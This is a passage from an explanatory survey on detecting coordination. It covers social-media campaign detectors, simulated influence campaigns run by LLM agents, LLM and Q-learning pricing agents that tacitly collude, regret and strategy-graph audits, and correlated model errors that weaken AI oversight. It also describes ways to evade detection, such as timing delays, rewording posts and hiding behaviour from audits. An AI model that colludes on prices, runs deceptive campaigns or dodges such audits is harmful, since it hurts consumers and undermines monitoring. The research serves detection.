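Real networks rarely have such a wide gap between strong and weak links. In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues report that researchers typically choose cut-offs arbitrarily, and that no standard value can work because similarities are distributed differently in each dataset and for each kind of action. Pacheco's team kept a fixed share of links, which adapts the cut-off to the dataset but always leaves some links, even if every account acted alone. Other researchers keep each account's few strongest links,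 or use statistical filters that can retain a weak link if it is unusual for its part of the network. Mannocci and colleagues add that the field still lacks well-defined null models, so readers seldom know how often independent accounts would exceed a given cut-off.

Most methods also require the matching actions to happen close together in time. Suppose Ana and Ben post the first kettle blog at 9:04 and 9:06, but post the second six hours apart. If the analyst counts only matches within five minutes, the second blog drops out of the top of the fraction and the similarity falls from 0.98 to 0.49, just below the cut-off of 0.5.

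The position of the window matters as well as its length. If the analyst divides the day into separate five-minute periods, 9:04 and 9:06 fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and the analyst misses the first match too. If a new five-minute window starts every minute instead, the windows overlap, and any two actions up to four minutes apart share at least one. The analyst can also start a window at each action, which catches every match within five minutes. Both methods need more computation than separate periods.

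The studies in the survey used time windows from one second to 11 days. Short windows suit tightly scripted accounts, which may act within seconds of each other, but miss looser groups. Longer windows pick up more coincidental matches. According to Jahn and Rendsvig, Schoch and colleagues, who looked for accounts posing as grassroots supporters of a cause, found that false positives increased once the window exceeded eight hours. An operator who knows the window can add delays to avoid detection.

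### What detectors compare

Early work at Facebook relied heavily on timing. In 2013, Beutel and colleagues used the company's internal data to find groups of users who had liked the same pages at around the same time. SynchroTrap, developed a year later with help from Facebook researchers, clustered accounts that repeatedly took the same actions at about the same times. Such methods work well against software that sends one command to a thousand accounts, but less well against sellers of fake likes who deliver them slowly. When Ikram and colleagues tested the 2013 method on accounts used by such sellers, it produced many false positives.

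Pacheco's team compared several kinds of trace, including retweets, hashtags, images and the use of one screen name by different accounts at different times. They define coordination as a "surprising lack of independence", which is closer to the statistical idea than most definitions. Later researchers have extended the pipeline to links, replies, videos, audio tracks and reports of rule-breaking. Most studies still use one kind of action at a time and look at Twitter, now X. A few count accounts as matching only if they share a combination, such as the same hashtag and the same mention in one post. This makes unrelated accounts less likely to match by chance, but it also makes matches less likely between members of a loosely organised campaign.

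Detectors that look for copied text need an extra step, because a campaign can easily change a few words. The analyst can convert each post into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Posts whose embeddings are close enough count as copies, and accounts that share many copies are strongly linked. This requires two cut-offs, one for posts and one for accounts.

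Some accounts never write anything and only like posts, which affects which posts a platform shows first. *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard, 2023) describes a test in which the researchers bought 100 Twitter likes for $3.85. The likes put a test tweet at the top of the main feed for Danish politics for several hours.

Jahn and Rendsvig collected likes from that feed for 30 days. Twitter revealed only the 100 most recent likers of a tweet, so their program had to send repeated requests. They then grouped users who had liked exactly the same tweets in the data. The method needed no text, timing or training data, and it found the likes they had bought along with several other large groups. Jahn and Rendsvig think coincidence is unlikely enough that the other groups deserve investigation, but they could not check who was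 behind them. An account needed only one like to be included, so two strangers who each liked the same popular tweet and nothing else would be grouped together. A match is therefore much stronger evidence if it covers a long and unusual list of likes.

Nizzoli and colleagues treat coordination as a matter of degree and replace the fixed cut-off with a moving one. They link users by similarity, use a statistical filter to remove uninformative links, and look for groups in what remains. They then raise the cut-off in small steps until only the strongest links are left. At each step they remove the links below the cut-off and look for groups again, starting from the previous groups. In the example of the four accounts, everyone starts in one group, which soon splits into two pairs. Cleo and Dov drop out when the cut-off reaches 0.07, and Ana and Ben last until it reaches 0.98. Each group gets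 a score based on how long it survives, and the analyst can see whether it breaks up gradually or all at once. This avoids an arbitrary line between coordinated and uncoordinated accounts, but a platform still has to draw one when deciding whether to suspend someone.

### Activists, dissidents and fake accounts

None of these methods can show whether the accounts are deceiving anyone. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to use, and the rally's organisers expected a larger crowd than they got. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the campaign as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the campaign did not use fake accounts or aim to mislead Facebook users. But a detector based on shared posts might well have linked the teenagers' accounts as strongly as those in a network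 of bots.

Deception can also be harmless. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities to avoid government surveillance. The pipeline will miss a lone fake account, because there is no other account to match it with.

According to Nizzoli and colleagues, a 2020 study by Vargas, Emami and Traynor tested earlier network measures under realistic conditions and found that they could not separate activists and fan communities from inauthentic campaigns. Researchers therefore usually find coordinated groups first and then examine them. They mostly judge authenticity with a bot score, which estimates how automated an account is. This can wrongly flag bots that openly declare what they are and miss the many deceptive accounts run by people. In their election data, Nizzoli and colleagues found that coordination and automation were separate properties.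 A bot score would not help researchers judge authenticity on a site where every account belongs to an AI agent.

### How researchers check their detectors

To measure a detector's accuracy, a researcher needs to know which accounts were coordinated. Outsiders almost never know this, and they cannot easily find out by having people label accounts one at a time, because the suspicious pattern is visible only across the group. Mannocci and colleagues describe three substitutes for this knowledge.

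Many researchers inspect the groups their detector has found for signs such as repeated messages, bursts of new accounts or later suspensions. This can reveal obvious mistakes, but it is easy to find something odd about a group that already looks suspicious, and they cannot tell from these groups how many others the detector missed.

Some studies test detectors against lists of accounts that a platform has removed for taking part in influence campaigns. Suppose a detector flags 100 accounts, including 60 of the 80 on such a list. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated, could be anywhere from 60% to 100% even if the list contains no errors, because the other 40 may be innocent or may belong to a campaign that the platform missed. The detector has found 75% of the listed accounts, but that doesn't mean it finds 75% of all coordinated accounts. If the platform found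 its 80 by looking for synchronised posts, a detector that does the same will score well, even though both will miss campaigns that avoid synchronised posting.

Takedown lists also depend on each platform's rules. Several companies found accounts from Spamouflage, a campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Google and Twitter classified it as an influence operation, but Reddit considered the posts low-quality and one-sided, not a breach of its rules. The same behaviour could therefore count as a correct detection on one platform and a false alarm on another.

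The remaining option is to simulate accounts whose roles the researcher knows. Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard created 1,900 simple agents that vote for or against posts of high or low quality. The 1,000 authentic agents judge quality independently and are right between 65% and 95% of the time. "Boosters" vote together in response to a hidden feature of the post, such as its source. "Distorters" vote against their own judgement in response to a shared cue. "Lone wolves" do the same in response to private cues, so they are inauthentic but uncoordinated.

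Coordinated votes can make the majority much less accurate in this model. Twenty-five authentic agents are enough for the majority to be right nearly every time. But if 100 authentic agents vote alongside 100 boosters that all approve a post, the majority will approve it whatever its quality. Since 75% of posts are good, the majority is then right 75% of the time.

The researchers' detector grouped agents with similar voting records, then tested whether each group's votes helped to predict post quality. It labelled the groups that did not help as inauthentic. Removing those agents made majority votes much more accurate. One of the two clustering methods tested found more of the inauthentic agents than the other. But the detector was given the true quality of every post, which a platform would rarely know, and the simulation included only the kinds of coordination its designers had thought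 of. The results show that likes can contain enough information to expose such groups, but they do not provide an error rate for a real site.

### Influence campaigns run by language models

Most of these detectors were designed to find coordination among accounts run by people or simple scripts. A language model can write a new message every time and select what to share without being told. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a campaign run by language models on a site modelled on Twitter. In their main experiment, 50 agents could post, comment, share and follow over 50 rounds. Ten of them had instructions to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, and half of these agents were sympathetic to the campaign while half opposed it. All the agents ran on Llama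 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024.

The campaign agents worked under one of three conditions, each of which the researchers ran ten times.

- With a *common goal*, each agent knew its task but not who else was taking part.
- With *teammate awareness*, each also had a list of the other campaign agents.
- With *collective decision-making*, the agents also met in private every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics. A separate agent selected the five most popular proposals.

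| Measure among campaign agents | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of original posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Similarity of what they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of possible links within the group that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |

Most of the difference between campaign and ordinary agents appeared even when the campaign agents did not know who their teammates were. In that case, 83% of their re-shares were of posts by other campaign agents, although each agent's teammates made up nine of the 49 other accounts. They presumably found each other through the candidate and the hashtag.

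Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply telling agents who shares their goal can produce almost as much coordination as joint planning. However, the prompt in the teammate-awareness condition also included instructions that agents "must actively coordinate" and that "Coordination is not optional". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to work with them.

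The list and the order together hardly changed the text, raising similarity from 0.86 to 0.87. The difference is statistically significant, but the test treated every pair of posts as independent, even though many pairs came from the same agents in the same run. In Orlando and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which had three runs per condition, the figures were 0.89 and 0.90, so similarity differed more between the two versions of the study than between the conditions.

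A larger simulation had 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, and each agent had a 4% chance of acting in each of 300 rounds. Text similarity among campaign agents was again between 0.86 and 0.91, and the similarity of their re-shares rose from 0.28 with a common goal to 0.40 with collective decision-making. But only 3% to 5% of the possible links within the campaign group existed, compared with at least 75% in the small simulation, so a cut-off for link density based on the small simulation would have missed the larger campaign.

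A search for identical posts could miss coordinated agents that reword their messages. Comparing the meanings of posts would probably distinguish those agents from the ordinary ones in this simulation. But the coordinated agents' posts were similar mainly because the agents shared a task, so this method might also flag independent supporters who had each asked the same model to promote the same candidate. The ordinary agents are a poor basis for estimating how often that would happen, because they had varied profiles, no campaign to run and opposing political views.

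The hashtag was a useful clue at first because only campaign agents knew it, but sympathetic ordinary agents soon began to use it too. A detector that links accounts by shared hashtags would therefore catch more and more of the agents the campaign had persuaded, and the hashtag's weight would fall as it spread.

Operators could also make the texts less alike. In their private meetings, the simulated agents suggested that each member emphasise a different part of the message but also that they share key phrases, and their posts ended up more similar than before. A more capable model might carry out such a plan better. Llama 3.3 was the strongest model that Orlando and colleagues tried, and smaller ones often failed to write posts that suited the campaign.

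Orlando and colleagues compared group averages and did not run an existing detector on their agents, so the study gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. Their site had no moderators, and a fifth of its accounts belonged to the campaign, a much larger share than on a real platform. A better test of a detector would include a second group of agents that use the same model and promote the same candidate but have separate operators and no shared plan. If the detector flagged both groups equally often, it would be detecting the shared model or goal rather than coordination.

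## How are colluding pricing and bidding algorithms told from competing ones?

Coordination is harder to detect in prices than in posts, because even competing sellers have costs and customers in common and watch one another's prices. Investigators of human cartels can look for a meeting or phone call where sellers agreed on prices, but separately run pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without any such contact.

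In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets where prices were set by programs using Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices of recent rounds. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the estimate based on the result. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could not exchange messages. Pairs of them typically settled somewhat below the price a monopolist would choose but well above the competitive price, which is what they would charge if they met only once. Groups of three or four also charged above the competitive price, but by a smaller margin.

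Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so many economists doubted that firms would use them. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-term profit, but did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the rival was a computer. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. They charged more when the instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit than when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The researchers later found similar behaviour with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

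### How a threat keeps prices up

Suppose two shops sell similar kettles, which cost each shop $20, and each day both choose a price of $24, $26 or $28. Each shop sells 36 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price) kettles a day. Its daily profit is then:

| Own price | Rival charges $24 | Rival charges $26 | Rival charges $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $48 | $64 | $80 |
| $26 | $36 | $60 | $84 |
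| $28 | $0 | $32 | $64 |

If the shops competed only once, both would charge $24, the only pair of prices at which neither would want to change its own. Both would earn more if both charged $26, but then either could raise its profit from $60 to $64 by cutting its price to $24.

Now suppose both shops charge $26 if yesterday's prices were both $26 or both $24, and otherwise charge $24. A shop that cuts its price earns $64 today. Tomorrow both shops charge $24 and earn $48 each, and the day after they return to $26. The shop that cut its price earns $112 over the first two days instead of $120. If it values a dollar of profit tomorrow at δ dollars today, cutting the price is a mistake when 64 + 48δ < 60 + 60δ, or δ > 1/3.

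The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained behaved in much this way, punishing a price cut for a limited time and then returning gradually to the earlier prices. In the researchers' view, this reward and punishment is what makes high prices collusive. They cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning programs kept prices high by holding back output. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future held back even more, although they could not have punished anyone. These programs had probably just failed to learn the best strategy.

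The language-model agents also responded to a rival's low price by charging low prices over several rounds, and the response faded with time. Fish and colleagues reset some simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

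In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured only whether prices settled and how high, arguing that consumers pay the price whatever reasoning produced it. They tested how well collusion survives when sellers differ, mostly using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

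| Language-model sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger model and one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future punishment, and a seller that cannot see its rival's price cuts cannot credibly threaten to punish them. In preliminary checks, the agents matched theoretical prices only to within 5%, so the result for five sellers may not differ from competition. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, which slowed collusion but hardly lowered the final price.

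### Price levels and price variance

The simplest screen compares actual prices with an estimate of the competitive price. The estimate requires knowing the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices, and an error in either can change the conclusion. In the kettle market, $26 is above the competitive price if kettles cost the shops $20, but it equals the competitive price if they cost $22.67 and the shops can charge any amount.

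A variance screen flags unusually stable prices. The reasoning is that a human cartel may be slow to change its price because each change requires a new agreement, while competitors respond as costs change. The screen is less useful for algorithms in a steady market, where prices have zero variance whether two programs compete at $24 every day or collude at $26. Colluding programs can even have more variable prices than competing ones if one colluder occasionally experiments and the other punishes it.

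Authorities therefore combine many indicators. Idowu and colleagues describe classifiers for public contracts, trained on past cartel cases, that examine the spread of bids and whether firms take turns winning. Some worked in countries other than the one they were trained on, and others remained useful when only some bidders colluded. However, classifiers can learn only from cartels that authorities have caught, and algorithms may collude differently. Researchers are also training programs to recognise price matching and retaliatory price changes, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). Competing firms also match and undercut each other's prices, so these programs would have to distinguish punishment from an ordinary response to a rival's price.

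### Bajari and Ye's tests for bids

Bidding for contracts provides more evidence, because each contract comes with several bids and some public information about the bidders. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003), by the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye, proposed two tests for sealed-bid auctions in which the lowest bid wins.

*Conditional independence* is the residual correlation test applied to bids. It predicts each firm's bid from public facts that affect costs, such as the firm's distance from the site and how much other work it has. If the firms' remaining costs are private and unrelated, a correlation between their residuals suggests that they prepared their bids together.

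*Exchangeability* means that if two competing firms swapped circumstances, their bids should swap too. Suppose firm A is 10 miles from one site and bids $100,000, while firm B is 30 miles away and bids $104,000. If the distances are reversed at another site and everything else is equal, B should bid about $100,000 and A about $104,000. But if the firms have agreed that A will win, B may bid $110,000 wherever the site is. The observer tests whether the same circumstances affect every firm's bids in the same way.

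Both tests require nearly complete public information, because any shared cost the observer misses will make the residuals correlated. A firm with an unusual cost structure can fail the exchangeability test without colluding. Hespanhol and Aswani, whose own test allows for imperfect play, object that methods without this allowance flag too many competing firms as colluding.

A cartel can also pass both tests. If every firm calculates its competitive bid and adds 10%, the correlations between residuals don't change, and all the firms still respond to their circumstances in the same way.

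### Missing close bids

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022), Sylvain Chassang and colleagues developed tests that rely less on knowing firms' costs. They found that very few losing bids for Japanese public contracts came close to the winning bid, which would be strange if the firms were competing.

Suppose a firm bids $100,000 for each of 100 similar jobs and wins 50 of them. In those 50 auctions, no rival bid less than $102,000. If the firm had bid $101,900 each time, it would have won the same 50 jobs and earned $1,900 more on each, whatever its costs. It could not have known its rivals' bids in any one auction, but over many auctions a competitive firm should notice that it can safely bid higher.

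Collusion would explain the gap between the winning bid and the others. If the firms have agreed who will win, the others can bid well above the chosen winner so that none of them wins by accident.

The observer needs the bids of every firm and enough comparable auctions to estimate how often a higher bid would still have won. The test allows for costs that change between auctions and for firms having information the observer lacks. It assumes that firms understand their chances of winning, so an inexperienced bidder could fail it. A cartel that knows about the test could tell its designated losers to bid just above the winner, which would close the gap between the winning and losing bids.

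### Regret

Chassang's reasoning also applies to posted prices. If a seller repeatedly passes up an easy profit, something other than competition may be influencing its prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) turn this idea into an audit of a single seller's records in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They count a seller as non-colluding if its prices are close to the best response to the market, including its rivals' prices. Unlike Bajari and Ye, they allow sellers' prices to be correlated, as hotels' prices are when demand rises on weekdays.

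*Regret* is the extra profit that a seller would have made with different prices if everything else had stayed the same. Hartline and colleagues use *calibrated regret*, which considers every way of systematically replacing one price with another:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Here p_t is the price on day t, u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned that day, and T is the number of days. The rule σ assigns each price a replacement, which may be the price itself.

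In the kettle market, suppose one shop has the following record for 30 days.

| Own price | Rival's price | Days | Daily profit | Best possible daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $24 | 10 | $48 | $48 |
| $26 | $28 | 17 | $84 | $84 |
| $28 | $28 | 3 | $64 | $84, at $26 |

The shop earned $2,100 in total. If it had charged one price all month, it would have earned $2,080 at $24, $2,040 at $26 or $1,280 at $28, so it has no reason to regret varying its price. But if it had charged $26 whenever it charged $28, it would have earned $20 more on each of three days. Its calibrated regret is therefore $60 over 30 days, or $2 a day.

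A weaker audit that compares a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which a seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It offers them a price of 0.30 and colludes with its rival at 0.66 on everyone else. No single price would have earned more, because charging the two groups differently is so profitable. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

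If two shops collude by always charging $26, each has a regret of $4 a day, because it could have earned $64 instead of $60 by charging $24. This calculation keeps the rival's price at $26, although the rival would have punished the cut. The prospect of that punishment makes colluding worthwhile, so leaving it out reveals the profit each shop gives up every day to avoid a price war.

Because the auditor may not know a seller's costs, Hartline and colleagues ask only for a plausible range and use the cost within it that gives the lowest regret. This protects honest sellers, but it can also protect colluding ones. If the auditor knows only that a kettle costs between $18 and $22, the two shops that collude at $26 can pass, because $26 would be the best choice for a shop with a cost of $21 and a rival charging $26. That shop would earn $50, compared with $48 if it charged $24 and $28 if it charged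 $28. Sellers can also avoid detection by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept both weaknesses because human sellers can already exploit them.

Ordinary sales records do not show what a seller would have sold at other prices, so the audited algorithm has to try other prices occasionally and record the probability with which it chose each one. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate the missing results. With enough data, a seller with adequate records and regret below a chosen limit will probably pass, and one whose lowest plausible regret is at least twice the limit will probably fail.

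A seller can fail the audit because it colludes, sets prices badly or kept poor records, so a failure would not show that sellers had acted together. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), which builds on the proposal, explains that failing the audit would itself break the suggested rule. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on collusion. A seller could also pass while colluding. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes profitable collusion that neither price-level tests nor regret audits can separate from honest bidding.

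### Judging the choice of algorithm

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that a Q-learning program reaches very high prices only against a rival with suitable settings, and that competing designers would not choose those settings. If they are right, very high prices would be a sign that the designers had coordinated.

Researchers simulated a market with two sellers, seven possible prices and customers who always buy from the cheaper seller. Each seller's pricing program had a designer, who chose how quickly it learned, how often it tried random prices and how much it valued future profit. Each setting had ten possible values, so a designer had 1,000 options, and the researchers simulated all one million pairs. They scored each program on its average profit over 40,000 rounds, after subtracting what it lost by experimenting.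 Each designer's choice was the best response to the other's in only one pair. Both programs in that pair had the same settings and chose a random price about 28% of the time. Their prices varied a lot and were on average only slightly above the competitive level.

Carissimo and colleagues propose a test that needs nothing but the two sellers' prices.

1. If the prices show little random variation, reject the hypothesis that the designers competed.
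2. If the prices vary but the two sellers follow different patterns, reject it.
3. If the patterns are similar but the average price is far from the bottom of the range, reject it.
4. Otherwise, do not reject it.

They suggest comparing the real prices statistically with simulated prices from competing and colluding designers.

The test treats a departure from one particular equilibrium as suspicious, but firms can depart from it for many innocent reasons. Two shops that charge exactly the competitive price every day would fail the first step. Carissimo and colleagues list competitive pricing as a possible explanation for failing that step, so failure by itself cannot count as evidence of collusion. Few real shops would want to set more than a quarter of their prices at random. Two firms might also buy the same software and keep its default settings without agreeing on anything. The researchers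 acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows which pricing algorithms they use. The language-model agents of Fish and colleagues also pose a problem for the general argument, because they reached high prices without anyone tuning them to each other.

### Strategy graphs

A price history shows only what an algorithm did in the situations that arose. If two kettle shops follow the $26 rule, both charge $26 every day. Two shops that always charge $26, whatever the other does, would leave the same record, although neither would punish a price cut. Nine pairs of prices are possible on any day, and this record contains the response to only one of them. A price cut by one shop would reveal the response to another pair or two, but colluding sellers rarely have a reason to cut.

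An auditor with access to the algorithms can test what they would do in all nine cases. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose such an audit in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. The auditor enters every possible combination of recent prices into a fixed copy of each pricing program and records the price it chooses. The auditor doesn't need the source code or the training data.

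The auditor then draws a *strategy graph*, with a point for each combination of prices and an arrow to the combination that follows. Every path along the arrows eventually reaches either one combination that repeats forever or a cycle of several. If two shops always charge $24, all nine arrows lead to ($24, $24). Under the $26 rule, every path ends at ($26, $26), but seven of the nine combinations lead first to the punishment at ($24, $24).

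| Measure | Both always charge $24 | Both follow the $26 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows that enter the final combination, including its own | 9 | 2 |
| Largest number of routes through one other combination, including its own | 1 | 8 |
| Average number of steps to the final combination | 0.89 | 1.67 |

The auditor can calculate these measures without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high. To check whether the measures indicate collusion, Eschenbaum and Meylahn began with a three-price game for which they knew all 101 equilibria. In every competitive equilibrium, the only route through any combination other than the final one was the route that started there. In every fully collusive equilibrium, at least five routes passed through one such combination.

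The researchers then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 possible prices. The largest number of routes through one combination had a correlation of 0.67 with how collusive the pair's profits were. But most of the competitive pairs were impatient programs, trained to give little weight to future profit, so the measure might have reflected impatience. The researchers therefore also paired patient programs from different training runs. Most of the collusion disappeared, because the programs had learned to deal with a particular rival. In a sample that combined these new pairs with the original patient ones, the correlation was 0.69, which makes impatience an unlikely explanation.

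The audit misses sellers who collude but punish a price cut by competing forever. Their graph has two separate parts. The smaller part contains the collusive prices, which repeat as long as nobody cuts. In the larger part, every route leads to the competitive price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the largest part of a graph, so these sellers look competitive. Of the 28 equilibria they classified as competitive, 27 were of this kind. The programs they trained rarely learned such strategies, but a person could easily write one.

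Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe their method as a screen and offer no cut-off for suspicion. A bottleneck may reflect an arbitrary response to a situation that rarely came up in training, and the graph alone does not show that the final price is high. The number of price combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of sellers. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, there are 225 combinations for two sellers and 759,375 for five. One arrow per combination also would not describe a language model, because its answers vary.

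The auditor also has to know that the program under test is the one that sets the real prices. Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of testing algorithms on artificial inputs. They warn that a company can hide bad behaviour from a test, as Volkswagen did in its emissions scandal, and that real markets may produce situations the auditor never tried.

### Parallel conduct in US law

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so US antitrust law requires proof of an agreement, which none of these tests measures directly. Courts do not treat high or parallel prices as an agreement. In a 1993 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

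In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to keep new competitors out and to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint could not go forward on parallel conduct alone. The customers had to allege facts that suggested an agreement, because each company might have had its own reasons to act as it did.

Courts therefore look for "plus factors", further evidence that makes independent action less likely, such as messages between rivals or conduct that would hurt a firm unless the others did the same. High regret resembles such conduct, since the seller is giving up profit that it could have made at its rivals' current prices. But a seller may give up that profit only because it expects rivals to retaliate, which is lawful without an agreement. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1988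 that a court has no practical way to order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices.

Language-model agents that avoid price wars on their own would be hard to prosecute under this approach. Firms that pass information to each other through a shared pricing service are easier to prosecute. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. That same year, San Francisco banned the use of such software to set rents, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* notes.

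In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company's software would stop using competing landlords' non-public data to recommend rents, and any non-public data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues think their simulations support the theory behind the case, because prices fell much closer to the competitive level when one seller had less data about its rival. The government's complaint focused on how landlords' data passed through the software, which an outsider could not have learned from the rents.

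## Why do systems act alike without any plan to coordinate?

Two landlords who never share data may still charge matching rents if each asks the same language model for advice, and investigators would find no messages between them.

Independent agents can act alike because they have the same task, get their news from the same source or run on the same base model, sometimes under different brand names. Models from different developers can also resemble one another, because they learn from overlapping parts of the public internet and their developers fine-tune them in similar ways, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

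The resemblance is easier to see when the answers are less random. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the program favours the more likely ones. Suppose a model that prices kettles gives $26 a probability of 60%, $24 a probability of 30% and $28 a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from these probabilities unchanged, so two sellers who ask separately get the same price 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, and the sellers match 65% of the time. At 0, it always picks the most likely price, so they always match.

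Given the model's probabilities, the sellers' outputs are independent of each other at every temperature. But an outside observer usually doesn't know which model the sellers use and sees only the matches.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so researchers who measure similarity subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

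*Error consistency*, a measure from research on image recognition, compares two shares. One is c_obs, the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The other is c_exp, the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Independent models score about 0 and models that miss exactly the same questions score 1. The two agents that agreed on 76% of questions when accuracy predicted 68% would score 0.08/0.32 = 0.25, whether the extra agreement came from copying or from question difficulty.

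Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this in a measure they call CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the same fraction but defines its parts differently for multiple-choice questions:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

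c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1).

Here p₁(o) is the probability that model 1 gives to option o, p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. An analyst who sees only final answers can assign a probability of 1 to the option each model chose.

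*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. It counts how often two models choose the same wrong option among the questions that both get wrong.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4. The three measures depend on how often the models give the same wrong answer to those 10 questions.

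| Measure | Same wrong answer on 8 of 10 | Same wrong answer on 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Agreement when both err | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| CAPA | 0.37 | 0.19 |

For the first column, c_obs is (70 + 8)/100 = 0.78 and c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653, which gives a CAPA of 0.127/0.347 = 0.37. In the second column, when both models miss a question, they choose the same wrong option less often than the one time in three expected from random guessing. CAPA is still positive because they miss so many of the same questions.

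None of these measures removes the effect of the questions. Two strangers may both say Sydney is the capital of Australia because it is a tempting mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and that existing measures don't account for either.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On Helm, which Stanford researchers run, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

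On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to two models' predicted agreement, and a shared base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers. On Helm, predicted agreement rose from 60% to 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas a shared developer added only 2 points.

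On the Helm leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed some 3,100 questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A match that close suggests a shared origin or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records, but the answers alone can't show which.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to prevent it. Goel and colleagues call this search for causes preliminary, and the models in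 both studies are old enough that current ones may be more similar to each other or less.

A model that oversees another may approve its errors because both make the same mistakes, and a developer could mistake this for collusion. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Each of the nine gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

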